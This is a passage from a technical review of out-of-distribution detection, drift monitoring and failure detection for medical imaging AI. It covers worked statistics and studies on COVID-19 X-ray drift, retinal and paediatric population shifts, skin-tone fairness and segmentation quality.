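A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the unfamiliarity scores of familiar images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let outliers have the same spread but an average that is d higher. Then:

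AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A wrist X-ray might have a d of 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. A threshold that catches 95% of wrists would flag about 1% of familiar chest X-rays. For a new pneumonia with a d of 1, the AUROC would be 0.76, and a threshold that catches 95% of cases would flag 74% of familiar images.

Training can make similar diseases even harder to separate. A classifier trained only to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs does better if all kinds of pneumonia produce similar features, so those features may not reveal a new kind. If a new disease looks exactly like a known one on an X-ray, no detector can separate them from the image alone, and doctors need another test.

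### Do vision-language models help?

ZIO, the 2026 detector for tissue slides, uses a vision-language model, which is trained on images paired with text. Such models may keep details that an ordinary classifier discards, because written descriptions contain more information than class labels.

Two studies from 2025 applied these models to medical images. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested existing detection methods on a range of general and specialised medical models. Their tests covered both unfamiliar content and changes in how images look, and they report that organising the text descriptions in a hierarchy greatly improved detection.

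*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting unknown diseases that resemble known ones. The method combines visual information from several levels of an image and trains on artificial outliers made hard to distinguish from familiar images. The paper reports better results than existing methods on three public datasets.

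Written descriptions of diseases are most useful when the missing disease already has a name. Developers of a skin classifier could describe hundreds of rare conditions without collecting many photographs. But nobody in 2019 could have described COVID-19, so a detector could only have flagged an image for matching the known diseases poorly.

### COVID-19 as a natural test

Most studies imitate a new disease by leaving a known one out of training. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, instead examined whether drift monitoring would have detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020. They used 239,235 frontal chest X-rays taken from January 2016 to December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada.

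The researchers had a classifier that looked for 14 findings on each X-ray, none of which was COVID-19. They compared three methods of drift monitoring:

- The image method used an autoencoder to turn each X-ray into 512 features.
- The output method used the classifier's 14 probabilities.
- The combined method used both sets of numbers.

Each method compared an older batch of images with a newer one by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

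MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If images in each batch have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another but only 0.55 to images in the other batch, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, a computer repeatedly shuffles the images between the two batches and recalculates the result. If 2% of the shuffles give at least 0.10, the p-value is 0.02. The researchers counted a p-value below 0.05 as drift.

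The combined method raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended. Kore and colleagues report no COVID-19 results for the other two methods, so it is unclear whether either would have detected the disease alone. In simulations with other changes, the output method was nearly as sensitive as the combined one.

Each test used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them. When the pandemic reduced the number of patients, the researchers lengthened the periods until they had enough images. They report that the alarms were delayed but not by how long. Each batch of 500 also included patients without COVID-19, so the batch size doesn't show how many infected patients the method needed.

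The alarm shows that the incoming images changed, but not that the method recognised a new disease. People with other illnesses also stayed away from hospital, which changed the mix of patients. Huang and colleagues point out that severely ill COVID-19 patients usually had their X-rays taken lying down, while healthier patients stood. The combined method could have responded to any of these changes.

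The change was probably large, because tests on batches of 500 images are not very sensitive. When Kore and colleagues simulated an increase in the proportion of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, even after they replaced half of the new batch with images of men. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays might take a large radiology department days and a small one months.

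The researchers did not correct their p-values for repeated tests, so more frequent testing would make a false alarm more likely. A hospital that ran 12 independent tests a year with a p-value threshold of 0.05 would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changed.

### Why measuring performance missed COVID-19

The classifier's average AUROC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. This AUROC measured how well the classifier detected its 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. COVID-19 often causes cloudy areas, called opacities, in both lungs. If the classifier correctly reported an opacity, its score did not fall, even though it could not identify the disease.

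Averaging across findings also hides changes. If the AUROC for one of 14 findings falls by 0.10 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.007. Kore and colleagues simulated changes in the proportion of patients from each hospital site and found that results for individual findings were more informative than averages, but noisier and harder to follow.

Performance figures also depend on correct labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports in this study. A new disease may change how radiologists describe images, so the labels can become less accurate at the same time as the classifier. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift monitoring to decide when to ask experts to label new images.

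Stable performance on the 14 findings could still be useful. The system may work just as well for a doctor who uses it only to find cloudy areas, even when a new disease causes them. The danger is greater if the system names the cause, for example by reporting bacterial pneumonia in a patient with COVID-19.

### Detecting the first patient and detecting a surge

The lung changes that COVID-19 typically causes were uncommon on X-rays before the pandemic but not unknown, so an X-ray from the first patient might have looked only slightly unusual. The biggest change was in how often such images appeared, which a detector that examines one image at a time cannot measure.

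Suppose a new disease raises an image's unfamiliarity score by one standard deviation on average, and the detector flags the top 5% of familiar images. The detector then has a 26% chance of flagging the first patient with the disease. If 10 of the next 500 patients have it, the detector will flag about three of them, along with about 25 of the others. The hospital can't tell from the flags alone that about three of the 28 flagged patients have a new disease.

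A monitor that averages the scores of all 500 patients has the opposite weakness. One patient with the new disease raises the average by 0.002 standard deviations, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.045. About 67 of the 500 patients must have the disease to raise the average by three times the typical chance movement. The monitor could detect a surge reliably, but only after dozens of patients with the disease had passed through the hospital.

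If a disease looks so different that it raises the score by four standard deviations, the single-image detector has a 99% chance of flagging the first patient, and the monitor needs only about 17 patients to detect it.

A monitor that keeps updating its reference images will stop raising alarms about a new disease that stays equally common, even if nobody has taught the classifier to recognise it. Kore and colleagues moved both the reference period and the period compared with it forward through time, so X-rays from the first wave eventually became part of the reference data. This helps explain why the end of the wave also counted as drift. A monitor with a fixed set of reference images from before the outbreak would keep raising alarms about the disease, but also about harmless changes that the hospital had already checked.

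## Do detectors notice a different patient population?

A hospital's patient population can change while every image still looks ordinary. Suppose 10% of a system's reference images came from elderly patients, and an OOD detector flags 14% of those images and 4% of the rest, or 5% overall. If the hospital takes over a geriatric clinic and half its images now come from elderly patients, the detector will flag 9% of images. But 86% of elderly patients will still get the system's output with no warning, even if the system is much less accurate for them. The detector is working as designed, because the reference data contain many images like theirs.

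### Retinal images from different groups of patients

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens tested ways of noticing such changes in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024). They used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The network detected only 66% of the cases that were serious enough to refer, which is too few for clinical use, but the researchers needed it only as an example.

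Its sensitivity ranged from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients. The figure for Native American patients is uncertain because they supplied only about 260 test images, and the published accuracy implies that about 45 of those showed disease serious enough to refer. The figure for white patients, 54%, comes from nearly 3,000 images. Latin American patients supplied about 70% of the images, and sensitivity for them was about the same as the overall figure.

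For patients who also had other eye diseases, such as cataract or glaucoma, the network's accuracy was lower (90% compared with 94%), but its sensitivity was higher (82% compared with 58%). This can happen if serious retinopathy was much more common among these patients, because the network then had more diseased eyes to miss. The figures imply that serious retinopathy was present in roughly 40% of their images and 10% of the others. A population shift towards such patients would therefore also cause a prevalence shift.

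Koch and colleagues compared three statistical tests, each designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed:

- The classifier test trains a new network to tell new images from validation images, then tries it on images it has not seen. If the two groups are alike, the network can only guess. With 500 unseen images from each group, guessing would be right more than 53% of the time in only about 3% of tests.
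- The kernel test trains a network to find features that separate the two groups as far as possible, then measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy, which Kore and colleagues used on chest X-rays.
- The output test compares the diagnostic system's own outputs, so it needs no new network.

The output test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = largest value of |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

F gives the share of images with an output at or below s. If 80% of reference images but only 65% of new ones have an output of 0.2 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other value of s, D is 0.15.

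The researchers simulated a shift by restricting the new images to a single group. The table shows how often the classifier test detected the shift after training on 1,000 images from each source.

| New images come only from | 10 tested | 50 tested | 100 tested | 500 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The lowest acceptable image quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
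| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rates for women are no higher than the false alarm rate. The classifier test needed 30,000 training images to detect this change 79% of the time, and the other two tests did not reliably detect it. People can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Missing the change would have done little harm, since the grading network had the same sensitivity for both sexes. Patient records would also show it much sooner. If 60% of patients are normally women, the chance of seeing ten women in a row is only 0.6%.

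Photographs too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference data, were far easier to detect. The classifier test needed about 50 images for testing, plus 100 for training. The output test also needed about 50 images, and the kernel test needed about 200.

Changes in ethnicity were easiest to detect when the new group had been rare in the reference data. The classifier and kernel tests detected a switch to only white patients every time after training on 100 images, and a switch to only African or Asian patients after training on 500. The classifier test needed 2,000 images to detect a switch to only Latin American patients, and the other two tests failed to detect it. A switch to white patients would have lowered the network's sensitivity by 12 percentage points, while a switch to Latin American patients would have left it almost unchanged. The more harmful of these two switches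 was easier to detect only by coincidence, because the tests responded to how rare a group had been rather than to the network's errors.

Real changes are usually much smaller than these. About 10% of the original images came from patients with other eye diseases, and the simulation raised that to 100%. A rise to 20% would be one-ninth as large. The number of images needed to detect a shift scales with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this smaller one would take roughly 80 times as many images, or about 4,000 instead of 50.

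The classifier test also depends on a capable network. When Koch and colleagues replaced their 50-layer network with a shallow one, the detection rate for lower image quality with 500 test images fell from 100% to 18%.

### Finding the cause of a shift

After an alarm, a hospital needs to know what changed, because the wrong correction can make matters worse. If a disease has become more common and nothing else has changed, the system's probabilities need a simple adjustment:

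new odds = old odds × (odds of disease now / odds of disease before)

If the share of chest X-rays showing pneumonia rises from 4% to 20%, the odds of disease rise sixfold, from 4/96 to 20/80. An X-ray that had a 20% probability of pneumonia before the change now has a 60% probability, because its odds rise from 0.25 to 1.5.

If a new scanner makes the system's outputs too high while pneumonia is no more common than before, the outputs may look just as they would after an outbreak. Adjusting for an outbreak would then push them even higher. Correcting for a new scanner when disease has become more common would hide the rise.

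Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, proposed a way to separate these cases without diagnoses for the new images:

1. Compare the new images with reference images twice, once using the system's outputs and once using features from a separate network. If neither comparison finds a difference, stop.
2. Use the outputs to estimate how common the disease is among the new images.
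3. Resample the reference images to match. If the estimate is 20%, for example, a sample of 100 would contain 20 X-rays with pneumonia and 80 without.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

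The last step can go wrong when a new scanner also alters the outputs. The outputs may then still differ after resampling, and the method will report only a change in the images, even if prevalence has changed too.

The researchers simulated shifts in chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States, and retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of changes in scanner, data source or patients' sex. When sex and prevalence changed together, it was correct in 75% of cases.

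Using both outputs and features was important. In tests with 1,000 chest X-rays, features revealed a change in scanner or in the mix of men and women every time, but a change in prevalence only 65% of the time. Outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence. The share of women fell from 51% to 25%, a smaller shift than the one in the retinal study, but it was probably easier to detect because men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray.

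The method cannot distinguish a population shift from an acquisition shift, because both change the images. However, a new scanner may require only a new threshold, while a new group of patients may require retesting the system's accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding information from records, such as patients' sex, but warn that this can reveal changes only in characteristics that someone has recorded.

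### Population shifts compared with artefacts

Detectors that examine one image at a time can be tested on patient groups that are absent from the reference data. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedOOD, a benchmark for this and other kinds of change. The familiar images are MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of brain tumour. A network classifies the tumours as glioblastomas, which are highly aggressive, or lower-grade gliomas. The detector uses a normalizing flow to estimate the likelihood of the network's features for each scan, and flags scans where it is low.

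In the table, FPR95 is the share of familiar scans that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD scans.

| OOD scans | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.00 | 0% |
| Other types of MRI scan, or CT | 0.94 | 23% |
| Artefacts and processing errors | 0.91 | 24% |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.81 | 72% |
| Unseen conditions and healthy brains | 0.68 | 73% |
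| Patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 | 85% |

The detector would have to flag 132 of the 155 familiar scans to catch 57 of the 60 African ones. The African scans also differed in quality and in how the disease appeared, which should have made them easier to detect than scans that differed only in population.

How the researchers prepared the scans may partly explain the result. They shrank each scan before the network processed it, which could have hidden differences in resolution. The detector also did poorly on familiar scans whose resolution they had deliberately reduced, with an AUROC of 0.62. They had also removed the skull from every brain scan and aligned the brain with a standard adult template, which erased some of the clearest signs that a patient was a child. A detector that ran before these steps might do better.

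### Children examined by adult systems

Hospitals usually know when a patient is a child, but their AI systems may not use that information. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR) memo *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022), every imaging triage tool the FDA had cleared by then was only for adults. Triage tools move scans with urgent findings up the radiologist's reading list. If a tool checks only adults, an adult with bleeding in the brain can move ahead of a child with the same condition. Many hospitals face this problem, since just over a quarter of children's CT scans take place at children's hospitals, according to ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022).

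The memo illustrates the danger with a child's brain haemorrhage. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes this example as a warning about a tool that failed to detect the bleeding, but the memo presents it as a case scenario, so it may not describe a real patient.

The British guidance describes a hypothetical case in which a child with a brain haemorrhage has a CT scan at a busy general hospital. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes the triage tool will flag it. The tool is not approved for children and does not move the scan up the list, so the report comes several hours late. The hospital then changes its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list.

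*AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022) anecdotally mentions at least two instances in which hospital staff assumed a child's scan was normal because the AI had not flagged it, when the AI had never analysed it. An OOD detector that runs only when the AI does would not have prevented this. The system needed to show staff that the scan had not been analysed.

Staff may also not be able to tell whether a tool is suitable for children. The Royal College of Radiologists cites research by Kelly and colleagues (2025), who found that suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

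Some adult tools do work well on older children. In *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Cavallo, Sher and colleagues tested a tool that detects brain haemorrhages on 1,996 head CT scans of patients aged 6 to 17 from 21 sites. It found 162 of 172 haemorrhages and raised 97 false alarms, similar to its performance in adults. However, radiologists reviewed a scan only when the tool disagreed with the original report, as classified by software. If both the tool and the report missed a haemorrhage, the study would have counted that scan as negative, so the true sensitivity may be lower.

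The results may not apply to younger children. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* describes a 2026 review that found models designed for adults performed worse on children, particularly those under 2. The article also mentions an adult system for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays whose sensitivity in children was as low as 19%.

### When recorded age works better than an image detector

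If a system is approved only for adults, checking the patient's recorded age is simpler and more accurate than using a detector to screen out children's images. In the FDA-led study of chest X-rays, the best detector missed about 15% of children's images and wrongly flagged about 15% of adults'. Checking ages would avoid both errors if the records were correct.

An image detector is more useful when the patient's age is missing or wrong, for example because an unconscious patient arrived without identification or someone entered another patient's details. It could also catch an adult whose anatomy is unusual for the system.

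Neither check shows whether the tool works for a particular child. The haemorrhage tool did well on patients aged 6 to 17, so a rule excluding everyone under 18 could deny them useful help. A cut-off at 6 would fit that evidence better, but the tool's FDA clearance covers only adults. Sammer reports that ACR's working group wants FDA documents to state the ages of the patients each tool was developed and tested on. This would help hospitals tell an untested age group from one in which the tool had failed.

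Excluding children can also harm them if adults then move ahead in the queue. ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* therefore calls on healthcare systems to consider the effect on children before using an algorithm only in adults. In an interview with Hall (2026) in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*, Sammer raised a similar question about extending the haemorrhage tool to children aged 6 and over, because younger children would still go without triage.

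### Skin tone and unequal flags

A hospital can check a patient's age but may have no record of their skin tone. Ethnicity is a poor substitute, because skin tone varies widely within ethnic groups. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) found that AI systems for diagnosing skin disease were less accurate on dark skin, so it matters whether a detector would flag the images that the systems got wrong.

The dermatology study by Roy and colleagues cannot show whether detectors notice a different patient population, because it included very few people with the darkest skin and tested only whether detectors recognised rare conditions. A detector can do well on that test and still fail to flag a common condition that the system misdiagnoses on dark skin.

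Flagging more images of dark skin would not necessarily make the system fairer. Suppose a system is right for 80% of patients with light skin and 60% of those with dark skin. The detector's reference data contain few images of dark skin, so it flags the images of 40% of patients with dark skin and 5% of those with light skin. Of 100 patients with dark skin, 40 would not get the system's diagnosis. If the flags were unrelated to the system's mistakes, 24 of those 40 would have had a correct diagnosis, and 24 of the other 60 would still get a wrong one.

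The developers could set a separate threshold for each group so that the detector flags 5% of both. More patients with dark skin would then be able to use the system, but it would still be right for only about 60% of those who did. To reduce the gap in accuracy between the groups, developers need to improve the diagnoses, for example by training on more images of dark skin and testing the result.

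Average results can hide this problem. If 10% of patients have dark skin, the detector in this example flags only 8.5% of all images, and the system is right for about 79% of the patients it accepts. Developers would need to report the share of images flagged and the accuracy on the rest separately for each skin tone. The effect on patients whose images the detector flags also depends on what the clinic offers instead. Prompt review by a dermatologist could be better than the system's diagnosis, while a long wait for an appointment could be worse.

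## Does a flag mean that the output is wrong?

An OOD detector flags images that look unfamiliar, but the diagnostic system may still analyse them correctly. The system may also make mistakes on images that look ordinary. For example, if its error rate is 5% on 900 familiar images and 20% on 100 unfamiliar ones, it makes 45 errors on the familiar images and 20 on the unfamiliar ones.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
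|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar image | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar images and nothing else. It would catch 20 of the 65 errors and withhold 80 correct outputs. The other 45 errors would reach doctors unflagged. The error rate among the outputs that doctors saw would fall only from 6.5% to 5%.

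A flagged output is four times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but the detector is much better at finding unfamiliar images than wrong outputs. Its AUROC is 1.00 for unfamiliar images. For wrong outputs, it is about 0.61, because the detector flags 31% of the wrong outputs and 9% of the right ones.

How often a flagged output is wrong also depends on how the image differs from the training data. If it shows a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, every answer the classifier can give is wrong. If it only comes from a new scanner, the correct answer is still on the list, so most outputs may still be right.

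Small changes can also cause errors without triggering a flag. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes, in summarizing earlier research, that detectors based on feature distances find stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how images are acquired that make a system less accurate.

### Judging a detector by the errors it prevents

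Most studies of OOD detectors give preventing errors as their purpose, but measure only whether the detector recognises images from a different source. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should measure the errors directly.

One objection is that "outlier" often has no clear definition. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape species that was not in its training images. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". The usual tests also reward a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

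Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend a measure from research on selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough. For an image x, a confidence score g(x) and a threshold τ, the rule is:

if g(x) ≥ τ, give the output; otherwise, withhold it

Coverage is the share of images for which the system gives an output, and risk is the error rate among those outputs. The perfect OOD detector in the example has 90% coverage and 5% risk. If another score also withheld 100 outputs but caught 40 errors, coverage would be the same and risk would be 25/900, or 2.8%. At least 20 of those 40 errors would have to be on familiar images, so the score would do worse in an ordinary OOD test while preventing twice as many errors.

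A risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every possible threshold. Take ten images, two of which the system gets wrong. If those two have the lowest confidence, the risk is 0 up to a coverage of 80%, then rises to 11% at 90% and 20% at 100%. The average risk over the ten coverage levels is 3%. Researchers call this average the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better. If the two errors have the highest confidence instead, the AURC is 49%. A score unrelated to the errors would give an AURC of 20% on average.

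AURC also falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, which matters because some ways of estimating confidence change the classifier. In one comparison on everyday photographs, ConfidNet was better than Monte Carlo dropout at ranking its own classifier's errors. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

The measure has weaknesses for medical use. It counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and it includes thresholds that no hospital would choose, such as one that withholds 90% of outputs. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses may call for a particular range of coverage.

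"A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification" compares a range of confidence scores on six image collections. No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across realistic kinds of change. On lymph-node tissue images from the Camelyon project that differed from the training data, softmax had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) of 6.3%, and Mahalanobis distance had 9.5% with the same type of network. Methods designed for OOD detection did best when the images showed something entirely unrelated to the classifier's task.

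In the 2025 OpenMIBOOD comparison, feature distances usually beat softmax on medical images. OpenMIBOOD measured how well detectors recognised shifted images, not how well they found the classifier's mistakes, so it does not necessarily contradict Jaeger and colleagues' ranking. Softmax confidence falls when an image resembles two classes about equally, and classifiers make many mistakes on such images, even familiar ones. The feature distance for the same image may be small because the training data contain many others like it. Only one of Jaeger and colleagues' six collections was medical, so their ranking may not hold across medicine.

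Some studies may have underrated softmax because of rounding. Computers round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those images. With one network on the lymph-node images, storing the raw scores with 16 bits instead of 64 reduced the AUROC for finding errors from 0.96 to 0.89.

### Silent failures in four medical tasks

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger applied the same approach to chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules on CT and microscope images of cells. They compared nine confidence scores on familiar images, artificially damaged images and images of kinds they had left out of training.

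The table shows AURC for softmax and for whichever of the nine scores did best in each test. The best score varied from test to test, so a hospital that had to choose one in advance should expect worse results than the last column shows.

| Test images | Softmax | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Chest X-rays, other collections | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.5% | 0.5% |
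| Skin lesions, other clinics | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Skin lesions, unseen subtypes | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Lung nodules, unseen appearance | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Cells, familiar | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| Cells, new imaging batches | 32.4% | 31.8% |

The worst result for skin lesions came from subtypes missing from the training data. The classifier only had to label each lesion benign or malignant, so one of its two labels was always correct. But many of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant lesions in the training data. On average, almost half of the remaining outputs were wrong even after the least confident ones were removed.

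Some scores also behaved in opposite ways under similar changes. Training the classifier to estimate its own confidence worked better than all the other methods on skin images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. Dropout made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. A good average across hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how well a score will work at the next one.

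Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent failures. They did not test Mahalanobis distance or any other feature distance, so one of those might have done better. Dropout and softmax had identical results in every test on skin images, which suggests that dropout had no effect there.

### When the output is an outline

Many systems outline an organ or a lesion instead of naming a disease, a task known as segmentation. Researchers usually compare the system's outline with a specialist's by calculating the Dice score:

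Dice = 2 × shared volume / (system's volume + specialist's volume)

If the system marks 100 millilitres of lung as diseased, a radiologist marks 80, and their markings overlap by 72, the Dice score is 144/180, or 0.80. A perfect match scores 1.

Few outlines are completely right or completely wrong, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) use a graded error, such as 1 minus the Dice score, in the risk-coverage curve so that they don't have to choose a cut-off. They point out that when a system moves to a new hospital, every scan is technically OOD, but only some of the outlines fail.

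The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also reflects how much each ranking mistake matters. Suppose four scans have errors of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72 and are ranked correctly from most to least confident. If the first two swap places, the outline that the system trusts most has an error of 0.50 instead of 0.10. Swapping the last two matters little because their errors differ by only 0.02. A standard rank correlation penalises both swaps equally, but AURC rises by 0.10 for the first swap and by less than 0.002 for the second.

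González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, compared flags with the quality of individual outlines. They trained a network on 160 CT scans of patients with COVID-19, then measured the Mahalanobis distance of features taken from the middle of the network. Their threshold accepted 95% of the training scans. On 70 scans from two other collections, the detector accepted 4%, while a softmax-based detector accepted 84%.

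The researchers counted an outline as poor if its Dice score was below 0.6. They plotted the scores against the distance, dividing the scans into the same four groups as the table at the start of this section. The detector flagged the poorly outlined scans from the new collections, but also many that the network had outlined well. It missed familiar scans on which the network had failed, for instance because the lesions were very small.

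The mismatch was clearer on 100 scans from the researchers' own hospital. Half the patients had COVID-19, and most of the others had different lung diseases. The network's outlines were much worse for the patients without COVID-19, yet the detector flagged 82% of their scans and 86% of the COVID-19 scans. The flags showed that the scans came from a new source, but not which outlines were likely to be poor.

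In one test, researchers added artificial defects to familiar scans, and the detector accepted 45% of the altered scans. The network still outlined many of the slightly altered ones well, so accepting those was reasonable, even though an OOD detector is meant to flag them. However, the detector also accepted several scans that the network outlined poorly.

### Detectors that ignore the output

A detector can recognise unfamiliar scans without using the diagnostic system. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) describes one that measures how much of a scan falls into each brightness range, then finds the training scan that matches most closely on this measure. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scans, it missed 25% of unfamiliar scans on average, compared with 31% for the best existing method.

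The results behind this average vary widely. The brightness method flagged every brain MRI scan from a dataset made with other scanners, but it missed 88% of chest CT scans from other scanners. Even the best method in that CT test missed 73%. The brightness counts contain no information about the network or its outline, so the method cannot distinguish a good outline from a poor one on equally unusual scans.

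The network in the MRI tests outlined tumours on the nerve for hearing and balance, so the correct output for a healthy brain was empty, and segmentation networks often produce that. But the benchmark treated healthy brains as OOD, so it rewarded detectors for rejecting these correct outputs. One simple check, which flagged outlines of unusual volume, caught all the healthy brains, probably because their outlines were empty. Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest counting such rejections as mistakes.

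### Defining unfamiliar images by the system's errors

Another solution is to call a scan OOD only if the system handles it badly. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for networks that outline the liver. They counted a Dice score below 0.95 as poor for most of the networks, but lowered the limit to 0.80 for one network because it reached 0.95 on only one scan.

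They first tried to calculate Mahalanobis distances from the networks' full set of features. For one network, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours and the result filled 75 gigabytes. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller number of combinations of them that preserve as much of the variation as possible. With PCA, the calculation took seconds and the distances identified poor outlines better.

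The table shows AUROCs for finding poor outlines. The second and third networks had the same training and test scans but different designs.

| Network | Poor outlines | Distance, all features | Distance, after PCA | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, first network | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| MRI, second network | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| MRI, third network | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
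| CT | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The third network produced only three outlines that counted as good, so its AUROC of 0.96 depends on how those three scans ranked. For the second network, a threshold low enough to catch all seven poor outlines would also flag about a third of the 345 acceptable ones. Woodland and colleagues reported results for the number of PCA combinations that worked best on the test scans, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

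No method was best in every test. Softmax beat the distance scores on the first MRI network and on CT, but the distance scores did better on the 352 scans from a different hospital. Dropout, tested with a separately trained network, ranked all 27 scans in the first test correctly.

Unfamiliar scans still did not always get poor outlines. In the test with 27 scans, six scans of one patient with a large liver tumour had much higher distances than the rest, but the quality of their outlines varied widely. By contrast, Woodland and colleagues describe an earlier liver system whose only two poor outlines in testing were on scans with features absent from its training data (abdominal fluid in one, a stent in the other).

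Researchers can also judge the outlines more directly. Zenk and colleagues trained several networks for the same task and averaged the Dice scores for all pairs of their outlines. Low agreement suggests that at least some of the outlines are poor, even if the scan looks familiar. This method consistently performed best on their five collections of 3D scans, but networks that make the same mistake will still agree.

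The random-forest detector for lung tumours, first posted in December 2025, instead ties OOD detection more closely to the task by using features from the tumour region. However, Vasiliuk and colleagues note that a score calculated only within the predicted outline cannot rank scans where that outline is empty and is unaffected by anything outside it. A detector that relies on the network to locate the tumour could therefore fail when the network misses the tumour.

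### Correct outputs without evidence

Counting prevented errors can undervalue a flag, because a doctor does not know which outputs are correct. In the example of 1,000 images, withholding 80 correct outputs looks wasteful only because the table shows they are correct. If those images come from a scanner on which nobody has tested the system, the hospital has no measured error rate for them, so it may have no good reason to rely on even the correct outputs.

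González and colleagues take a similar view of their detector's needless flags. They would rather the detector be uncertain about a good outline than confident in a poor one, partly because even trained radiologists may not notice that an outline of COVID-19 lesions is wrong.

A confidence score has the same problem, because its threshold is also set using particular images. In the lymphoma study by Syrykh and colleagues, a threshold that worked well on slides from Toulouse failed to flag many wrong diagnoses on slides from Dijon. A risk-coverage curve from one hospital may therefore not describe the errors at another.

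This argument justifies caution with flagged outputs, but not withholding them permanently. Withholding a correct output can delay treatment, especially where few specialists are available. Withholding flagged outputs also doesn't prevent errors on familiar images. A hospital could use an OOD detector to withhold outputs for which it lacks evidence, then use a confidence score to look for errors among the rest. In the example, 900 familiar images would remain after the first step, with 45 errors. If the hospital then used the confidence score to withhold another 90 outputs, including 27 of those errors, the error rate would fall to 18/810, or 2.2%, at a coverage of 81%.

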